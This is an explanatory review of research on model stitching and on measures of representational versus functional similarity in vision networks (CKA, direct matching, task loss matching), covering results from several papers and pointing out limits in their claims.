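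In a layer with 32 or 64 channels, a strict one-to-one match leaves 97% or 98% of the weights at zero. The last task loss result is close to this, with about one or two connections per channel. So a nearly one-to-one match recovers all but a fifth of the receiver's performance. Csiszárik and colleagues infer that the relation between two representations is usually more than a pairing of units. The penalty may exaggerate this drop in performance, because it also shrinks the weights that remain.

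A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which units in two networks should match one to one. If an exact linear map (plus constants) relates the networks' activations at two adjacent layers, then every ReLU unit used for the task in the first of these layers has a counterpart in the other network, apart from a change of scale. This is because a ReLU puts a bend in the next layer's response at the point where its unit crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a bend, so the other network must have one in the same place.

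The matched share of units is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number a network of that design needs to solve the task. If a layer has 64 units and the network needs at least 48 to solve the task, at least 75% of them match. The sparsity results are consistent with this bound because the linear match between two Tiny-10 networks is only approximate, and the networks may not need all their channels for CIFAR-10. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate matches, which guarantees only approximate pairs.

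They conclude that the choice of measure matters little when a task is hard enough for the size of the network. This may be true of linear maps and one-to-one matching, but it does not follow for CKA, because the theorem allows each matched ReLU unit to have its own scale, and rescaling single units can lower CKA.

### Which notion is right?

The experiments show that representational and functional similarity are different properties. A stitch can work almost perfectly while CKA is low, and CKA can be 1 for activations that the receiver cannot use as they are. These results make CKA wrong only if usefulness to a receiver is the right standard. If an unused feature becomes a hundred times larger, someone who wants to exchange layers can ignore the change, but someone who wants to know which images a network places close together has a good reason to count it.

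Under some definitions, two representations can be functionally similar without being representationally similar, but not the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* calls two representations representationally similar if each holds all the information about the image that the other holds. They then hold the same information for every task whose answer depends only on the image. Holding the same information for one task does not make them representationally similar, since two networks may keep the same information about an animal's species but different information about the background. A high CKA does not guarantee that two representations hold the same information for every such task, as the earlier example of (10a, b) and (10a, c) showed.

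Functional similarity has no agreed measure either. Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that direct matching can be too strict because it counts errors that don't affect the late layers, and that task loss matching can be too forgiving because it can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes decisions. They acknowledge that no independent standard exists for deciding which version is most faithful.

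A similarity measure can at least be tested for a specific purpose. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* found little research on how representational and functional similarity are related, but describes one study that deleted units from ImageNet networks. CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the resulting changes in behaviour better than CCA did, so the indices carry some information about function.

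CKA and direct matching did poorly at a more practical task in *KLAS*, which looks for good places to join a small and a large transformer. CKA recovered 5.5% of a set of connections known to work well, and direct matching recovered 33.3%. Comparing the category probabilities that a simple classifier reads from each layer recovered 88.9%. The set came from a rule of thumb rather than from trying every possible connection, and the joined networks received further training. CKA's low score therefore shows that it missed most of one good set of connections, but the connections it selected might also have worked.

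## What does a successful stitch show about equivalence?

Lenc and Vedaldi defined equivalence as φ'(x) ≈ E(φ(x)), but they trained E on the classification loss and concluded that the features were equivalent if the stitched network performed as well as the originals. The two-number example shows that a stitched network can perform that well even when E doesn't reproduce the receiver's features. The map (a, b) → (2b, a) reproduces them, and the map (a, b) → (0, a − b) doesn't. Both give the right answer for every image, because the receiver subtracts half of its first feature from its second, which gives a − b with either map. For the image (3, 1), the second map outputs (0, 2), while the receiver's own features are (2, 3).

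Infinitely many other maps work too. If

E(a, b) = (pa + qb, ra + sb),

the answer is right for every image whenever r = 1 + p/2 and s = q/2 − 1, so any choice of p and q will do. Only p = 0 and q = 2 reproduce the receiver's features, and nothing in the task loss favours that choice. Some of these maps also give the late layers inputs that no image could produce. If b always lies between 1 and 5, for example, the receiver's first feature lies between 2 and 10 and is never 0.

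Bansal and colleagues wrote that supervised and self-supervised networks have "nearly equivalent representations" in the sense that they can be stitched together with little loss in performance. This defines equivalence by performance, and it leaves open whether the stitching layer recovers the receiver's features or produces a different input on which the receiver performs nearly as well.

### Late layers in place of early ones

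Lenc and Vedaldi's 2019 paper showed that a network's deep features can replace its early ones. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found the same for small ResNets in *Model Stitching*, first presented at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop. They had expected each layer of the sending network to work in only one place in the receiving network, or in a few neighbouring places. Deep features could also replace early ones when the stitch was between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. With untrained networks, accuracy was low almost everywhere, so the stitching layer could not have solved the task alone.

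Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may keep much more detail about the image than people usually assume, or the stitching layer may give the receiver features that differ from the expected ones but still lead to the right category. They call the second explanation the "hacking" hypothesis.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether ordinary stitches were hacking the receiver by training a second set of stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's features. If the ordinary stitches were hacking it, their outputs should have been many orders of magnitude further from those features than the second set's outputs. They were usually further away, but by less than predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

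These results weaken the 2019 claim that deep layers cover early ones. Covering requires a map that reproduces the early features, and the stitches showed only that deep features can serve the same function as early ones. The results don't contradict the 2021 experiments of Bansal and colleagues, who joined only corresponding layers.

### Is a layer most similar to itself?

Balogh and Jelasity tested the hacking hypothesis more directly in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (AAAI 2025). They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with the networks of each type differing only in random initialization. They then checked whether each layer was most similar to itself within its own network and to the layer at the same depth in another network, as it should be.

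The table shows how often each method passed. Direct matching appears twice because it can be scored by the stitched network's accuracy or by how closely the map reproduces the receiver's activations. The rates for guessing are based on the number of candidate layers, which was eight for the ResNets and twelve for the transformers.

| Method | Same layer, ResNet-18 | Same layer, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNet-18 | Corresponding layer, transformer |
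|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by fit | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The first two columns give the strongest evidence against task loss matching. When a layer is stitched to itself, the identity map is a perfect solution, and training started from that map. Yet some other layer scored higher in about a third of cases for the ResNets and three quarters for the transformers.

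Part of the failure may come from the check itself, which counts only the highest score. When many layers reach nearly perfect accuracy, a few test images can determine their order. But a measure that scores many layers close to the maximum still can't identify the equivalent one. The last column is weaker evidence about task loss matching, because every method did badly on it.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training a stitching layer on the task loss produces activations the receiver never normally gets. To check, they trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from its activations for unrelated images. They gave the detector both normal activations and the output of a stitching layer. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random stitched activation as more unusual than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 means the detector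 cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it separates them completely.

With task loss matching, most scores were close to 1, even where the stitched network was very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers stitched to themselves got unusual activations even though training started from the identity map. With direct matching, unusual activations went together with low accuracy.

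This is good evidence that real stitching layers often resemble the map (a, b) → (0, a − b), but it doesn't prove that the unusual activations cause the wrong rankings. Balogh and Jelasity also say it is unclear how far the problem extends to other tasks and models.

Bansal and colleagues' claim that networks with different random starts can be stitched with a low penalty still holds, because it concerns only performance. But a low penalty can't show that corresponding layers are equivalent if unrelated layers do equally well. The 2015 claim that Conv1 and Conv2 are interchangeable is better supported, because stitched activations looked normal in early layers, and Li and colleagues had matched the first two layers of AlexNet-type networks fairly well without using a task loss.

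Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are not functionally similar. If a map fails even when it is free to produce unusual activations, a stricter map is unlikely to succeed. This reasoning supports the 2015 claim that late layers are specialised, which is based on stitches that performed poorly. The argument depends on training having found a good map, and Lenc's comparison with the Caffe network makes that assumption reasonably safe for the scene-trained sender.

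### Stitching colours into a digit classifier

Two networks that classify the same images equally well may rely on different features of those images. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching detects this. They added coloured backgrounds to the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One network learned to recognise the digits while the colours varied at random. Another learned to name the colours of plain patches with no digits.

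Smith and colleagues then trained stitching layers on images in which every digit had its own colour. The colour network could supply features to the digit network at every layer they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone. The digits were still visible in these images, though, so some information about their shapes might have passed through the colour network.

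They ruled this out by training and testing the stitching layer on plain colour patches, with a receiver that had been trained on grey digits and recognised digits with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network assigned the colours to the ten digit categories with 100% accuracy at every layer. The colour patches contained no digits, so the sender's features couldn't have contained any information about digits.

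Smith and colleagues next replaced the sender network with artificial data. They generated a random list of numbers for each category, added noise to make many examples, and fed these through a stitching layer into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% when they inserted the examples before the first or second residual block, but 96.6% before the third and 100% at later points. The intact ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs is 76.1%.

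Their explanation is that the sender's features form a separate cluster for each category, and the stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a place that gives the desired answer. Accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters overlapped. For ten categories, a linear map with added constants can easily do this, acting as a look-up table with ten entries. It can send ten points to any ten targets as long as none of the points is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. Ten random points almost always meet this condition if each has at least nine numbers, and a ResNet-18 has 512 numbers per image just before its classifier.

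In a further experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself using its own training images, but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, particularly in the later layers. The stitching layer had learned to turn the features of one digit into features that the late layers classified as another. Training with the unshifted labels would have produced a different map between the same two representations, and that map would also have succeeded, so success cannot show that a map connects matching contents.

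The 2021 control with untrained networks doesn't detect this problem. An untrained network's deep features don't form clear clusters by category, so the control shows that a stitching layer cannot create such clusters. Two networks with good clusters could still have formed them from different evidence.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that several of these experiments depart from the usual procedure because the receiver had never learned the task used to train the stitching layer. The results prove that stitching can succeed without shared information, but they don't prove that this happened between the ImageNet networks in earlier studies. Two networks trained on the same photographs are much more likely to use similar evidence than a network and a set of random numbers.

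Not every pair of networks can be stitched successfully. When Smith and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet photographs with altered textures as the sender, an ordinary ImageNet receiver reached at most 49.2% accuracy. They suggest that the sender separated the categories less well, or that the stitching layer needed better training.

Several earlier claims therefore need a narrower reading. The 2015 conclusion that all the features are compatible to some extent is still true of accuracy, but it is only weak evidence that the features share content. The penalties of the scene-trained sender still show that its late features are less useful for recognising objects, which is enough to support the claim of specialisation. The 2021 prediction that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations gets much less support from the low penalties in late layers than it seems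 to, because any two accurate classifiers should have well-separated categories there.

When a stitched network had a lower error than the original receiver, Bansal and colleagues also took this as a sign that the sender's features were better. Smith and colleagues found a counterexample, in which the colour network's features improved the digit network and, at some layers, the digit network's features improved the colour network. Since the two sets of features can't each be better than the other, an improvement in one direction isn't enough to rank two representations. The 2021 result for more training data is safer than this example suggests, because it included a sender with no advantage in data.

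### Does direct matching solve the problem?

Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the map by direct matching and scoring it by the accuracy of the stitched network. Shifted labels cannot influence the map because the fitting uses no labels.

They also checked whether the resulting accuracy reflects a loss of useful information, by deleting directions from a layer as Ding and colleagues had done. Across three datasets and two architectures, the rank correlation with a linear classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching and from 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures always ranked the altered layers in the same order.

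Direct matching, which fits the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's features at the join, can miss a usable map. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it failed at some layers even between networks that differed only in their random initialization. Mai and colleagues found a likely reason in large vision transformers. Their directly matched stitching layers reproduced the receiver's features at the join very closely, but the final features were much further from the receiver's own, especially when the join was early. The frozen layers after the join can accumulate and amplify small errors.

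Their remedy, training the stitching layer to match the receiver's final features, also needs no labels. In one test they trained the layer on 1.1 million general images instead of images from the task, and then trained a linear classifier on the stitched network's output. With DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP2 as the receiver, accuracy on satellite photographs was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% when they trained the stitching layer on satellite photographs. On a set of animal species, the figures were 77.5% and 77.3%. A stitching layer trained without a task's labels or images cannot be a look-up table for the task's categories, so this is better evidence of a general relation between two representations than an ordinary successful stitch. However, they joined the networks close to the end, and the result may not extend to early layers.

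Direct matching also fails to detect some differences in what the networks rely on. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured pixel that indicated the category. On ordinary images, the sender did little better than guessing. They stitched it into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using images that contained both the object and the pixel. The late layers looked very similar under both direct matching and task loss matching. Clustering would produce this result, because the pixel and the object divide these images into the same ten groups.

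Their stricter test did detect the difference. It trains the stitching layer on artificial images that the sender represents almost exactly like real ones. For the pixel-trained sender, an artificial image doesn't need to show a recognisable object, so the receiver can respond to it quite differently than to the real image. Similarity between these two networks fell to chance, much further than it did between two ordinary networks with different random starts.

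Athanasiadis and colleagues, who presented this work at ICML 2026, also applied the stricter test to networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Ordinary stitching made these networks look similar to normally trained ones, but the stricter test showed clear differences. The 2021 claim about different random starts holds up better under this test than the claim about self-supervised training, where the fall was sharper.

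### What the stitching loss says about information

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, also presented at ICML 2026, Almudévar and Ortega keep the task loss but give it a more precise meaning. A is the lowest loss that any permitted stitching layer can achieve, and B is the intact receiver's loss. Both are cross-entropy losses, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct category.

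Suppose someone may predict the category only with the receiver's late layers, using either the receiver's own features or the sender's features after a stitching layer. With only the sender's features, the best possible loss is A. With both sets available, it is the smaller of A and B. The benefit of adding the receiver's features is therefore

A − min(A, B) = max(0, A − B).

Almudévar and Ortega use the term "usable conditional information" for what the receiver's features add about the category, given the sender's features and the permitted predictors. If the best stitched network has a loss of 0.35 and the receiver has a loss of 0.30, the value is the difference, 0.05. If the stitched network instead has a loss of 0.25, the value is zero.

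So the stitching penalty, measured in loss with negative values set to zero, is an amount of information in this restricted sense. The result is exact, but it follows largely from the definition, which permits only the predictors that stitching compares. These predictors can use either set of features but not both together. The formula also assumes the best possible stitching layer, so poor training makes the estimate too high.

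Almudévar and Ortega score a pair of layers by the lower of its two relative accuracies, because a value of zero in one direction is not enough for functional similarity. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks and found that the two directions often gave very different results. By this standard, the fifteen stitches of 2015 cannot establish equivalence. The two-way stitches between SimCLR and supervised networks in 2021 do support functional similarity for CIFAR-10's categories.

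Good stitches in both directions still don't show that two networks hold the same information. Almudévar and Ortega state a theorem that a perfect stitch exists if and only if the sender holds all the information about the category that the receiver holds. They assume that the stitching map E can be any function and that the receiver's late layers make the best possible predictions from its features. The "if" part is correct, but the "only if" part has a counterexample.

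Suppose two categories are equally common, and an image's colour and shape each indicate the right one 90% of the time, with independent errors. One network stores only the category indicated by colour, and the other only the category indicated by shape. Either can replace the other with no change in loss, so both stitches are perfect. But each network holds information that the other lacks, because someone who knows both cues can be 98.8% certain of the category when they agree, compared with 90% from either alone. The proof wrongly assumes that a sender holds all the receiver's information if it leaves no more uncertainty about the category than the receiver does. The formula for usable information is unaffected, because its predictors cannot combine the two cues.

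### From the features to the task, but not back

The opposite inference, from representational to functional similarity, is sound because representations with the same information about an image also have the same information about its category. An exact match between their features also guarantees a successful stitch. Almudévar and Ortega assume in their proofs that each network always gives the same features for the same image, and that applying one permitted map after another gives another permitted map.

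Real representations match only approximately. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, the probability of a relative accuracy above 95% approached 1 as the share of variance explained by the map approached 1. Many pairs also reached that accuracy when the map explained little of the variance, so high accuracy does not imply a close match, in practice as well as in theory. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to bound the error after stitching. Such a bound can be too loose to be useful, since CKA can be almost 1 even when the sender lacks information the receiver needs.

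How much a successful stitch can show depends on the task. If two representations hold the same information about a detailed set of categories, they also hold the same information about any broader groups made from them. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 larger groups. With the same networks, functional similarity was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the categories. The few exceptions occurred where similarity was already high, and Almudévar and Ortega attribute them to noise in training.

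A good stitch on the 100 categories is therefore stronger evidence than one on the 20 groups. When the task is to reconstruct the image itself, which is the most demanding case, functional similarity becomes the same as representational similarity. The stitches between AlexNet and the Caffe network used ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include many similar breeds of dog, so they test for more shared detail than a task with a few broad categories. But they can't show whether the two networks keep the same information about things that don't determine the category, such as the background.
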